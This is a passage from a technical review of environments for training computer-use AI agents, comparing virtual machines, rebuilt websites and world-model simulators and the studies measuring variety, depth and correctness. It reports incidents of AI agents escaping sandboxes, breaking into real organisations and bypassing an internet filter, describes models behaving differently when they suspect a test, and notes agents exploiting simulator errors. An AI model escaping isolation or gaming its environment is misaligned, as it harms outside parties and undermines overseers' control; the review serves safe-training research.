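Several of the weak points above are in the environment, such as a leaked file or a setting that the agent can change. Live websites are poor places to train agents, even though they are realistic and developers don't have to build them.

Suppose an agent practises the meeting request on a real calendar, in groups of eight attempts. The first success moves the meeting to Friday, so the next attempt has nothing left to move. Moving the event back by hand would not unsend the emails to the five attendees, and eight successes would send 40 emails. At eight attempts per task, one pass over the 10,858 training tasks in CUA-Gym would take nearly 87,000 attempts.

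Many useful tasks also require a login. Awadallah and colleagues consider it dangerous to let agents, especially those with little training, act in logged-in accounts without oversight. But an agent that practises only on public pages never sees what happens after it sends a message or confirms a purchase.

Websites often limit how many requests a visitor can make, which slows training down. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Sherry Yang, 2026) explains why slow environments can also make training less stable. Large training systems collect attempts and update the model at the same time, so by the time a slow attempt gets its reward, the model may have changed considerably. GSPO and GRPO correct for this with a ratio of new to old probabilities, but they rely on that ratio staying close to 1. When it doesn't, a few attempts can dominate the update, or clipping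 can remove most of the training signal from late attempts.

Website content also changes, which can make tasks impossible, and an agent learns nothing from an impossible task. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the original tasks in Mind2Web went out of date within two years.

Wang and colleagues say that a program can't set up, inspect or reset the state of a real website, so their method of checking that state to assign rewards wouldn't work there. Developers can still use live sites to gather demonstrations of tasks that only read public pages, such as comparing prices, but they need a substitute for tasks that change a site's state.

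### Three substitutes for a live website

The most direct substitute is real software in a virtual machine, a computer simulated by another computer. A developer installs a mail program and a calendar, saves a snapshot of the whole machine, and restores it before each attempt. A second option is to rebuild a website as a working copy with its own database. A third is to have a model predict the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action, without running the software shown on the screen.

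*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates environments that run on code from those in which a neural network predicts what happens next. Virtual machines and rebuilt sites both run on code. The difference matters most for rewards. A calendar that runs on code stores a definite start time for a meeting, which a program can look up, but when a model predicts the screens, the start time is whatever the model last wrote or drew.

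| | Real software in a virtual machine | Rebuilt website | Model that predicts screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Installation, configuration and sometimes a licence for each program, and a whole machine for each attempt | Construction and testing of each site, after which many attempts can share it | No software to install, but a model call for every step |
| Realism | Exact for the program itself, but the developer has to supply the accounts, files and other people | Limited to the features that the builders copied | Covers almost any software, but can show something the software would never do |
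| Reset | Restore the snapshot | Reload the starting data | Start again from the first screen |
| Access to state | Good, but each program may need its own tools | Complete, because the developer wrote the database | None beyond the simulated screens and the model's other outputs |

A developer can combine them. CUA-Gym uses 16 real desktop applications and 94 rebuilt web applications, for example.

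### Rebuilding a website from recorded use

FaraEnvs is the name of the six synthetic websites that Awadallah and colleagues built for Fara-1.5. They cover email, calendars, scheduling, media streaming, marketplaces and the management of machine-learning experiments. The construction goes like this:

1. People carry out tasks on the kind of site the team wants to copy, and the team records what they do.
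2. A coding agent, GitHub Copilot, turns the recordings into a specification. From this it writes the pages that the user sees, the server behind them, a database, and a script that fills the database with the life of an invented person.
3. People try the copy and report what is wrong. The first version typically has buttons that do nothing, missing edge cases, and actions whose effects are inconsistent. The coding agent repairs these faults, and after three to five rounds the copy behaves like the site in the recordings.
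4. A language model explores the finished site, both by clicking through it and by querying its database, and proposes tasks that fit the data.

Inventing the data for a simulated site takes as much care as building its interface. The email site contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with project threads, recurring colleagues and calendar invitations that are consistent with one another. A task can therefore mention "Thursday's project meeting", and the agent can find out from earlier emails who is supposed to attend. A calendar filled with random entries would support only the simplest version of such a task.

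The recordings also limit what the copy can do. If the team never recorded anyone moving just one meeting in a weekly series, the coding agent might leave out the dialog for choosing whether to change one event or all of them, and reviewers who compare the copy with the recordings could miss the omission. An agent trained on the copy would then get no practice with a choice that comes up often in real calendars.

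### Building 94 sites without human reviewers

CUA-Gym-Hub, the web part of CUA-Gym, replaces the human work with agents. Wang and colleagues choose which applications to copy from data on occupations and the software people use at work, and add some less common ones for variety. For each application, a planning agent researches the real product, collects screenshots, and writes a specification of its features, data and page layout. A building agent writes the application. A testing agent then opens it in a browser, tries every interactive element, and compares the result with the specification. It sends any differences back to the building agent, and the two agents repeat this until they agree.

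This is how the team reached 94 sites rather than six. However, the testing agent can check a site only against the specification. If the planning agent wrongly assumes that deleting an event leaves its invitations in place, the building agent will program that behaviour and the testing agent will approve it. Screenshots of the real calendar wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, because they don't show what a click does.

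Wang and colleagues designed the applications so that one copy can serve many tasks. Before an attempt, a program sends the application a complete starting state, such as a list of messages, contacts and events. Without changing the code, they show the same mail application with an empty inbox, with a project deadline and several unanswered threads, and with a large backlog. Similarly, one calendar could serve for the meeting request both with and without the client call on Friday.

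Each attempt also runs in its own session. Eight agents can use one mail application at the same time, and if one deletes the meeting, the other seven still see it. The application can report, inspect or reset the state of a single session on request. It can also list what changed during the attempt, which the reward program can use to check the result.

Rebuilt sites can also be too tidy. WebForge, a benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, addresses this with an agent that adds pop-up advertisements, cookie prompts and network delays to each generated site. Another agent replays the intended solution in a real browser to confirm that the task is still possible. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed, so about a quarter were unusable. The sites are files that open in a browser without a server, which makes them easy to distribute. However, this also puts the answers on the agent's side, so WebForge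 has to encrypt them.

### Generated sites at real addresses

An agent can often tell from the address bar that a rebuilt site is a copy. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a system that the Chrome browser's developers built to prevent this. When the agent types www.youtube.com, its browser shows that address but loads a page from a generated site on Google's own machines.

The browser runs inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. Every request the browser makes goes to a local program called a proxy, which returns the generated site instead of forwarding the request to the internet. Chrome would normally block this, because attackers use the same trick to impersonate banks. A real website proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority the browser trusts, so the engineers added their own authority to the sandboxed browser, and the proxy issues certificates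 in its name as needed. This works only because Google controls the browser, so it doesn't give outsiders a way to impersonate websites to ordinary users.

The generated sites come from a process much like CUA-Gym-Hub's. A person describes what a user should be able to do on the site, a research agent writes the requirements, and a builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then click through the pages and report faults. In Google's demonstration, one repair introduces a new fault, which the critics catch in the next round.

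Google did this because a model that suspects a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. The company found that an obvious sandbox address raises that suspicion, and that agents also notice when sites feel static or half-finished. The post presents the system mainly as a tool for evaluation and security testing, but also mentions training. The security tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page. Because the engineers control every page, they can put such instructions in the text, an image or an invisible label at any point in a task.

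Disguising simulated sites as real ones could also be useful in training. If an agent can tell the two apart, it could learn to be careful on only one kind, and its score in simulation would then poorly predict its behavior on real sites. Google's post doesn't report a test of this.

### Simulators that are themselves models

Every site described so far takes time to build, and copying all the software people use would take a very long time. A world model avoids the construction by predicting what the software would do. Sherry Yang divides such a simulator into three parts: a model of how the environment changes after an action, a model of the reward, and a model of which tasks people set. In the usual notation, the first part draws the next state from

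s_{t+1} ~ P( · | i, s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t)

where i is the instruction and the rest is the history of states and actions. When the agent clicks "Save" in a simulated calendar, the model reads the history and produces the screen that it expects to follow. The agent acts on that screen, and the prediction becomes part of the history for the next step.

Errors can accumulate in a world model because its later predictions build on earlier ones. Suppose the agent chooses "Don't send" in the dialog about notifying meeting attendees and later opens the Sent folder. Real software would show no message about the meeting. A world model stores no mailbox, so it has to infer from the earlier click that the message should be absent. If it generates one anyway, later predictions will treat the message as real, and a reward model that reads the screens may reward the agent even though the attendees were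 never notified.

#### Text-only simulators

Most of these simulators represent a screen as text, either as an accessibility tree (a structured list of buttons, fields and labels that screen readers use) or as a shorter description. Producing text takes less computation than drawing an image and suits language models, but an agent that works from screenshots can't train on it directly.

*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes UI-Simulator, which uses GPT-4o-mini without extra training. For each action, the model first writes a one-line overview of the next page, then a detailed draft of its contents, and finally converts the draft into a structured page with a position for every element. Ordinary code handles predictable actions such as scrolling. A teacher agent explores these simulated pages, and afterwards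 a model writes an instruction that fits what the agent did. If the teacher moved an event to Friday, for example, the instruction would be to move that event to Friday. The resulting demonstrations are used for imitation, so the simulator doesn't have to compute a reward.

Training on the demonstrations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebArena's 812 tasks from 2.34% to 6.28%, or from 19 tasks to 51. Another small model went from 0% to 8.6% on AndroidWorld. A version that could look up some recorded experience from the test environments and focused on tasks of medium difficulty reached 7.14% on WebArena and 13.4% on AndroidWorld.

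More surprisingly, when Yiming Wang and colleagues collected a similar number of demonstrations on WebArena's own websites, the model reached only 4.31%. They explain that real searches often found nothing and some pages required a login, whereas the simulator could always generate a suitable result. This produces more usable demonstrations, but it presumably also gives the agent less practice at recovering from empty searches, which real users often encounter.

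*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, which trains agents by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The simulator is a language model that reasons about each action, describes the next state and predicts the reward, which is 1 only if the agent has completed the task. To keep its predictions consistent, the model also reads the history, the instruction and several similar examples from earlier attempts. It generates variations of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

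The table compares success rates on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, after reinforcement learning in the benchmark's own websites or in DreamGym.

| Agent model | GRPO, benchmark's websites | GRPO, DreamGym | PPO, benchmark's websites | PPO, DreamGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1% | 12.7% | 7.3% | 10.0% |

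Chen and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the success rates exceed 30%, which their own table contradicts. Agents trained in the simulator still did better in all six comparisons, but WebArena lacks a good way to reset its websites, which put the agents trained there at a disadvantage. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark where ordinary reinforcement learning works, the two kinds of training gave similar results. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, training in the real environment worked better every time. This suggests that a simulator helps most where the real environment is hard to train in, not that agents learn more from its simulated websites than from working ones.

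Chen and colleagues' description of this training as using no real data applies only to the agent. The simulator learned from recorded attempts at the same benchmarks, although a few thousand steps were often enough. Without the simulator's reasoning, average success on WebArena fell from 13.3% to 7.3%. Removing the history made the simulated states drift off topic and contradict earlier ones.

Two simulators from 2026 learned from far more data. One, *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026), learned from 1.06 million trajectories and can simulate more than 30 steps. About 425,000 came from random crawlers and from agents that explored websites or carried out tasks, and the rest include conversions into other formats. An 8-billion-parameter agent that imitated 8,000 simulated attempts improved by 10.9% on WebArena, and a 14-billion-parameter agent by 9.2%.

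This approach still requires live websites, because the crawlers clicked buttons and filled in forms on them, but developers can collect the data once and then train many agents without going back. The filtering may introduce a bias. Xiao and colleagues removed every step in which an action had no visible effect, since the cause was often a slow connection. A simulator trained on the remaining steps may have learned that every click has a visible effect.

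*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, simulates phones, websites and desktops as well as command lines, search and software tools, and learned from more than 10 million trajectories. For the three graphical settings, it predicts text rather than pixels, although it can write a phone screen as HTML for a browser to display. Developers can instruct it to simulate unusual conditions, such as a nearly full disk or a tool that returns only part of its results. The team argues that this control, more than lower cost, is the reason to use a simulator when a real environment exists. It reports that adding simulated training produced better agents than training in real environments alone. However, the improvements it names are on tool-use and search benchmarks, so they are weak evidence for agents that use graphical interfaces.

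*DynaWeb* (2026) also applies reinforcement learning to simulated attempts at web tasks, and mixes in recordings by experts. The recordings should limit the damage from simulation errors because they show real pages.

#### Visual simulators

A simulator for agents that read screenshots has to generate those screenshots. *AutoGUIWorld* (Cheng Yang, Yifan Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a general image generator. The generator first draws a starting screen from a description of the operating system, the open windows and the visual style. A language model proposes a task that fits the screen and plans every action in advance, along with the change each should cause. Another model turns each planned change into an instruction for the image generator, which edits the current screenshot to make the next one. A separate tool finds the coordinates of each click, and quality checks remove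 faulty steps.

This produced 79,266 training examples for Ubuntu, Windows, macOS and Chrome without running any of that software. Training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to imitate them raised its score from 33.0% to 40.8% on OSWorld, from 19.4% to 27.9% on Windows Agent Arena, from 28.1% to 45.0% on macOSWorld, and from 14.0% to 32.2% on ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software. The same base model did worse on all four after training on 350,000 examples from AgentNet, a collection of human demonstrations, though the two agents were tested with different settings.

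Performance in Chrome fell from 39.0% to 26.0% on OSWorld tasks and from 11.2% to zero on Windows Agent Arena tasks. Chrome supplied 44% of the training examples, so a shortage of data can't be the reason. The overall gains are large enough to show that an agent can learn something about real software from drawn screens, but they don't guarantee improvement in any particular program.

An automated audit of 42,526 simulated desktop steps found that 3.04% of the new screens didn't match the action. Most of the mistakes involved typing, dragging, scrolling or keyboard commands, and some screens contained document text that nobody had entered. Cheng Yang and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate in longer attempts. If the errors were independent, about 31% of 12-step attempts and 71% of 40-step attempts would contain at least one. The true figures could be higher if one wrong screen leads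 to another.

When an agent learns by imitating simulated attempts, faulty steps do limited harm because quality checks can delete them before training. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent acts on each screen as soon as it appears, and it may learn to exploit simulator errors that work in its favour. The simulated attempts also follow a plan in which everything works, and nearly all of them succeed, so the agent sees few error messages or unexpected dialogs.

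*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes another error of visual simulators, called an identity shortcut, in which the simulator repeats the current screen when the next one should look substantially different. For example, after the agent drags the meeting to Friday, the simulated calendar might still show it on Thursday. The agent would then have reason to repeat an action that had worked. The paper's model predicts a compact numerical summary of the next screen instead of drawing it. This summary helps an agent choose between actions but gives it no screen to practise on.

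### Keeping practice separate from the world

All three kinds of environment must isolate each attempt from other attempts and from the outside world. Snapshots, database resets and separate sessions keep attempts from affecting each other. A world model is the easiest to isolate from the outside world, because a simulated "Send" button isn't connected to anything. A rebuilt site doesn't need an internet connection either. Real software is harder to isolate because programs normally download updates or connect to a server, and a developer who permits some connections has to ensure that the agent can't use them for anything else.

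Large AI companies can misconfigure test environments. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, reports that the company halted external security evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

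The other incident happened during training on September 20, when an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this wider pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites.

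In both cases the agents reached real systems from an environment that should have been closed. Developers can reduce this risk by testing the isolation before training starts, using a program that tries to reach the internet from inside the environment. They can also add protection that works even if the isolation fails. For the meeting request, they could give the invented attendees email addresses under a domain reserved for testing, so that no message would reach a real person even if somebody connected the mail server to the internet by mistake.

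## Which properties of an environment improve training

Isolation keeps practice safe, but how much an agent learns depends on the environment's software and tasks. A developer with a limited budget can spend it on variety, depth or correctness. Variety is the number of applications the agent practises on, depth is how much of each application works, and correctness is whether the tasks can be solved and the rewards are right.

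A developer could build 100 calendars with different layouts in which the agent can only change an event's date. These would have variety without depth, because the attendees have no calendars or inboxes of their own and the agent can practise only half of the meeting request. One calendar with repeating events, invitations, replies and permissions has depth, but the agent may learn where the buttons are in that calendar and struggle with a different layout. Either environment could also be incorrect. If the date field doesn't register what the agent types, the agent can't move the meeting. If the verifier checks for 11:00 when the instruction gives another time, it will reject every attempt that follows the instruction. A single page with one event and an accurate check would be correct but teach the agent very little.

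### More tasks or more applications

Wang and colleagues ran two scaling tests for CUA-Gym with the smaller of their two models. In the first, they ran reinforcement learning on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, starting from the same warmed-up model and using the same settings each time. On OSWorld-Verified, the two smaller runs levelled off closer to the starting score. The run with 12,000 tasks improved earliest, reached the highest score and showed no sign of levelling off, so more tasks might have helped further.

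Repeating reinforcement learning for different sets of applications would have cost too much, so the second test used imitation. The model learned from successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in rebuilt web applications:

| | 3,000 demonstrations | 6,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 applications | Lowest score | Not tested |
| 80 applications | Modestly higher | Highest |

With 3,000 demonstrations in total, going from 10 applications to 80 helped modestly. Doubling the demonstrations for the 80 applications to 6,000 helped considerably more. Wang and colleagues conclude that volume alone can't replace variety, but they didn't train on 6,000 demonstrations from 10 applications, which was the only way to test this directly. If that run had matched the one with 80 applications, variety would have added nothing at that scale. They also point out that the best model had only 75 demonstrations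 per application, while the worst had 300. But the best model also had twice as many demonstrations in total, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

OSWorld-Verified may also understate the value of variety. It mostly covers desktop software, so it can't measure whether training on 80 websites helps an agent use a new one.

In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) varied the number of applications over a wider range. They had coding agents set up 200 real programs, from word processors to medical imaging software, and trained a 2-billion-parameter model to imitate successful attempts by the much larger Kimi-K2.5. A model judge scored the test tasks with partial credit. The average score rose from 12.7 to 22.5 out of 100, and the share of tasks completed in full rose from 1.6% to 4.4%.

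Each doubling of the training data added about 3.5 points, whether the smaller sets kept all the tasks for only 50 or 100 of the 200 applications or kept 25% or 50% of the tasks for all 200. Both series end with the same full set, so if the rough trend holds throughout, a quarter of the data gave about the same score whether it came from 50 applications or 200.

That average combines familiar and unfamiliar software, where the results were very different. A model trained on a quarter of the applications improved from 16.7 to 24.2 on those applications, but only from 12.3 to 14.1 on the rest. Models trained on a quarter or half of the applications got 65–87% of the benefit of full training when tested on software they had practised with, but only 22–27% on other software. So an agent that will use only one company's calendar needs practice mainly in that calendar, while one that must use any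 calendar needs a broad training set. Even then, a small model carries over only part of what it learns to unfamiliar software. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that larger models may generalise better, but they didn't test any.

### When more demonstrations stop helping

In Microsoft's *Echoverse* project, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built twelve environments. Ten are complete applications, including a mail program, a calendar, a bank and a site for booking accommodation, and the other two are for practising one kind of interface control each. The team collected 21,009 demonstrations from GPT-5.4 that passed a check against the application's database. After a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was trained to imitate them, its average success rate over fourteen sets of test tasks rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. In the calendar environment, the smaller model's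 success rate rose from 13.6% to 66.9%.

Twelve of the fourteen test sets use environments from training, so most of this improvement is on familiar software. Pandya and colleagues also tested on live websites to see how much of the improvement carried over. Increasing the demonstrations from 6,400 to about 20,000, with the same environments in the same proportions, kept raising the average score in simulation. On the live sites, the WebVoyager score barely changed (54.8% to 55.6%), and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. But adding environments kept raising the WebVoyager score, which was highest with all twelve.

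Pandya and colleagues' explanation is that each environment contains a limited amount of skill that is useful elsewhere. This fits the results, but if each new environment also brought its own demonstrations, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of adding environments. The plateau in Echoverse doesn't contradict CUA-Gym, because it begins only at 6,400 demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues saw a benefit from doubling 3,000 demonstrations to 6,000.

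### The case for depth

Pandya and colleagues define depth relative to the tasks. An environment is deep if an agent can carry out every workflow the tasks need through the interface, and if each workflow changes the database precisely enough to check. For the meeting request, a calendar needs invitations, replies and delivery to other people, but it doesn't need to import public holidays. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026), a blog post about the project, gives the example of a cancelled meeting that has to disappear from both people's calendars.

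The builders turn the workflows into claims that agents can test on the running application. For example, one claim might be that every attendee's calendar shows the new time after the organiser moves an event. Coding agents repair the application until at least 95% of the claims hold and no serious fault remains.

To test whether depth matters, Pandya and colleagues built a shallow and a deep environment for each of two websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and Hugging Face. They trained one model on the shallow pair and another on the deep pair, then tested both on the live sites:

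| Live site | Before this training | Shallow environments | Deep environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

Each site had only a few dozen test tasks, so five points on Allrecipes is about two tasks, and the claim that shallow practice can be worse than none depends on those two. The improvement on Hugging Face is more convincing, at about six of 37 tasks, and the agent ran out of steps on 9 tasks instead of 15.

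The two training sets also differed in other ways. The blog post says that exposure was "held equal", but the full paper says only that the sets were comparable in size and were not matched one for one. More importantly, tasks in the shallow environments were short and self-contained, while in the deep ones early actions affected later ones. The longer tasks may therefore have helped regardless of the environments' depth. Training a third model on short tasks in the deep environments would have separated the effect of the tasks from that of the environments.

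### Practising one control

Sometimes an agent fails because it can't operate one control. It may find the project meeting and open the right form, then fail to pick Friday in an unfamiliar date picker. Another complete calendar would add only one more date picker to its practice. Echoverse therefore has an environment with 100 small pages that present date pickers in different forms and settings, and a similar one for search filters. Pandya and colleagues tested the agent on types of control that it had never seen:

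| Training | Unseen date pickers | Unseen filters |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Date pickers only | 54.0% | 82.1% |
| Filters only | 50.7% | 84.1% |
| Both | 57.3% | 84.8% |

They interpret the gains as evidence that the agent learned a rule instead of a layout, and that the two skills support each other. But practice with filters improved performance on date pickers by 16.7 points, nearly as much as the 20.0 points from practice with date pickers. Most of the gain must come from something common to both, perhaps operating a browser and knowing when to stop. The starting model had seen only enough demonstrations to learn the format of its actions, so it still had such basics to learn.

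Adding ten complete applications to these two environments didn't improve the score on the unseen date pickers. The model trained on all twelve scored 52.0%, slightly less than the one trained on the two alone.

### Solvable tasks and consistent software

Generated websites often contain tasks that nobody can complete. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 websites in six fields, including banking, education and healthcare. Before any repair, the sites had 12.4 defects each on average, and only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. The paper sorts the defects into four types, which in a calendar might look like this:

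- Structural: the link to Friday's page leads nowhere.
- Semantic: an attendee's address is placeholder text.
- Consistency: the week view shows the meeting at 14:00 and the event page shows it at 15:00.
- Feasibility: the event form has no way to save a new time.

Feasibility defects were less common than some other defects but the most likely to block a task. The repair system uses ordinary code to check links, database fields and whether every page is reachable, and it uses language models to look for other defects. It fixes defects in order of dependence, so it restores the link to a page before rewriting the page. It stops when no known serious defects remain and every task has a sequence of actions that meets its success condition.

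Zhang and colleagues compared this with no verification and with four other ways of checking the same sites. AutoGen is a general framework for making several models work together.

| Verification | Defects per site | Possible tasks | Tasks people completed | Time per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 48.6% | 36.9% | – |
| Fixed rules | 9.8 | 53.2% | 27.2% | 0.5 min |
| One GPT-4 verifier | 6.2 | 70.4% | 54.3% | 12 min |
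| Majority of five verdicts | 5.8 | 79.6% | 69.1% | 35 min |
| AutoGen | 5.1 | 88.7% | 89.2% | 28 min |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.3 | 94.8% | 91.4% | 18 min |

Zhang and colleagues trained a very small agent, with under 10 million parameters, by reinforcement learning with PPO. On generated sites held back from training, agents trained on verified sites did better than agents trained on unverified ones. Adding rewards for partial progress helped only a little on the unverified sites, where the progress checks could be wrong. They also report better results on three outside benchmarks, WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++.

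With the full method, the agent's success rate was 58.7%. Removing the feasibility check lowered the share of tasks that could be completed to 75.6% and the agent's success rate to 38.5%. Removing the rewards for partial progress instead left the sites unchanged but lowered the success rate to 42.6%, so the reward design mattered almost as much as the feasibility check.

Training also depended on whether the environment followed its own rules, even when most tasks were possible. In the full system, software checks every lasting change, such as a submitted form, against the site's rules before saving it. Without this check, 93.9% of tasks were still possible, but the share of changes that broke a rule rose from 2.8% to 14.3% and the agent's success rate fell to 48.1%. A calendar with this kind of fault might save a meeting on the wrong day even when the agent did everything right.

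These results isolate the effect of correctness most carefully, but they come from a tiny agent that reads page code and chooses from a list of actions. No baseline tests the easier remedy of dropping tasks that the agent never solves. Samplers that favour tasks of middling difficulty would already remove most impossible tasks without repairing them. However, they would also remove possible tasks that are too hard for now, and they wouldn't catch a verifier that rewards the wrong result.

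### Repairing the environment during training

Pandya and colleagues look for defects before training and again when the agent fails. After a failed attempt, other agents examine whether the task was possible, whether the software worked, and whether the verifier checked the right thing. These agents repair any fault in the environment, task or verifier, and keep the remaining failures as a guide to what the model should practise next. They are not allowed to make a task easier just to raise the success rate.

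One repair can restore many tasks. On the accommodation site, agents couldn't reliably operate the guest-count control, though a person might never have noticed a problem. After it was fixed, 78% of the affected bookings could be completed, up from 48%. In the team-chat application, the verifier no longer matched the data. Once corrected, it could grade 99% of tasks, up from 34%.

After two rounds of such work on the accommodation site, a model trained on the site's tasks scored 38.5%, compared with 16.2% for one trained on the first version. But each model was tested on its own version's tasks, so some of the increase may come from a fairer test. Pandya and colleagues argue that the parts of this work can't be separated, because repairing the software makes new tasks possible. They could have tested both models on the final tasks, which would have shown how much the repairs improved training.

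The repaired verifiers check that the required change is in the database but deliberately allow other changes, so that an agent isn't penalised for starring an email. An agent that moved the project meeting but also cancelled the client call would presumably pass.

Reinforcement learning then used five of the environments, with database checks to assess the result and a model judge to assess individual steps. This raised the imitation-trained model's average score on 125 held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. The blog post gives 69%, apparently because the score peaked at 69.6% before settling near 68%. The improvement shows that the environments are usable for reinforcement learning, but there was no matching run in unrepaired environments to show how much the repairs contributed.

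### Comparing the studies

| Study | Agent's size (parameters) | Training method | What varied | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 35 billion | Reinforcement learning, imitation | Tasks, applications, demonstrations | Desktop benchmark |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 2 billion | Imitation | Applications, tasks | Familiar and unfamiliar desktop, web and phone software |
| Pandya and colleagues | 9 billion | Mostly imitation | Environments, demonstrations, depth, repairs | Simulated applications, live websites |
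| Zhang and colleagues | Under 10 million | Reinforcement learning | Verification, partial-progress rewards | Generated websites, web benchmarks |

The evidence is strongest for correctness. It comes from a controlled comparison, and the effect is also to be expected, because attempts at an impossible task can't succeed and a wrong verifier rewards the wrong behaviour. The evidence for variety is more mixed. In Echoverse, adding environments kept raising the WebVoyager score after extra demonstrations had stopped doing so, but CUA-Gym found only a modest benefit in its one comparison with equal data. Aggarwal and colleagues found much larger gains on software the agent had practised with than on unfamiliar software, which is a reason to train on many applications. Depth has the weakest support, because its one direct test covers only two websites and also changes task length.

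The sizes of these effects can't be compared across studies, partly because the three imitation studies used three different teachers. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same small model separately on demonstrations from each of five teachers, its average score on four applications ranged from 15.8 to 25.3, a bigger difference than they got from doubling their training data twice. The best student learned from Kimi-K2.5, although Claude Opus 4.5 was much better at the tasks.

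No study varies all three properties while holding the model, the teacher and the amount of data constant. Until one does, it seems sensible to repair tasks first, because Zhang and colleagues' method takes only 18 minutes per site and every later attempt benefits. A developer could then keep a few calendar applications out of training and test the agent on them regularly. If scores stop rising on these but keep rising on the training calendars, new applications are probably a better use of the budget than more demonstrations in the old ones.

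## Transfer from simulation to live software

Transfer is the part of a gain made in simulation that remains on live software. A good score on a simulated calendar, even one kept out of training, doesn't show that the agent can move a meeting in its user's real calendar. Roboticists ran into this problem first. They train robots in simulators because practice on real machines is slow and can be dangerous, but simulators tend to leave out details such as friction, sensor delays and changes in light. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, call the mismatch between simulator and reality the sim-to-real gap and warn that it carries over into whatever a model learns from the simulator.

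### Four gaps

Li and colleagues define an environment partly by three functions: what the agent observes, how the state changes after an action, and what reward follows. A simulation can get any of these wrong, and its developers can also choose the wrong tasks. For the meeting request, the four gaps might look like this:

- What the screen shows: the live calendar has a different layout, and a banner covers part of Friday.
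- How the software responds: the live calendar notifies attendees automatically when an event moves. The simulated one didn't, so the agent learned to email them itself, and now it tells everyone twice.
- Which tasks occur: the simulated user had one project meeting on Thursday and named it. A real user may have three, or may just ask the agent to "push Thursday's thing back a day".
- What the reward counts: the simulated check looked for a message with the new time in each inbox and ignored duplicates. Attendees who get two notices may wonder whether the meeting has moved again.

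One gap can also hide another. Here the difference in how the software responds causes the duplicate message, but the reward doesn't penalize it, so the agent would still get full marks if the developer ran the old check on the live calendar.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a simulated attempt and a live attempt start from the same state with the same request. After each action, the software responds with a new screen and perhaps a hidden change, such as a sent message. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the simulated and live responses at any step. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same event. If ε = 0.01, the probability of any event at any step differs by at most one percentage point between the simulation and the live software.

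It is then possible to pair simulated attempts with live ones so that, at each step, both get the same response with probability at least 1 − ε. While the responses match, the agent faces the same situation in both and can take the same action. Over H steps, the probability that a pair separates at some point is at most Hε. If the final reward lies between 0 and 1, a separated pair can differ by at most 1, and a pair that never separates can differ only through errors in the reward itself. Let δ be the average size of those errors. Then

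|expected simulated reward − live success rate| ≤ Hε + δ

For H = 50, ε = 0.01 and a perfect reward, the bound is 0.5, so an agent that succeeds in 80% of simulated attempts could succeed in between 30% and 100% of live ones. The chance that a paired simulated and live attempt diverge is more exactly 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, which still allows a live success rate as low as 41%.

This bound is a warning about long tasks rather than a prediction, because it assumes that every difference between the simulated and live software changes the result. An advertisement in a new place counts as much as a broken "Save" button, even if the agent ignores advertisements. In the meeting example, the live calendar always sends notices and the simulated one never does, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless, although the agent still moves the meeting correctly. The bound also assumes that both calendars get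 the same requests, so it leaves out the gap in tasks.

Developers often care more about whether an improvement carries over to live software than about the score itself. The simulator may overestimate the improved agent's score and underestimate the old one's, so the difference between the scores can be wrong by twice the bound. Over 50 steps with a perfect reward, at least part of a ten-point improvement is certain to carry over only if ε is below 0.001.

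### The argument for simulation first

Since no simulator is likely to meet that standard, the case for using one has to rest on evidence. It has four premises:

1. Agents need more practice than live software can cheaply and safely provide.
2. A simulator can score that practice more accurately than a judge watching live software.
3. Most of what agents learn in simulation works on live software.
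4. A small amount of live data can correct the rest.

If all four hold, developers should do most of the training in simulation and turn to live software late and sparingly.

#### The price of live practice

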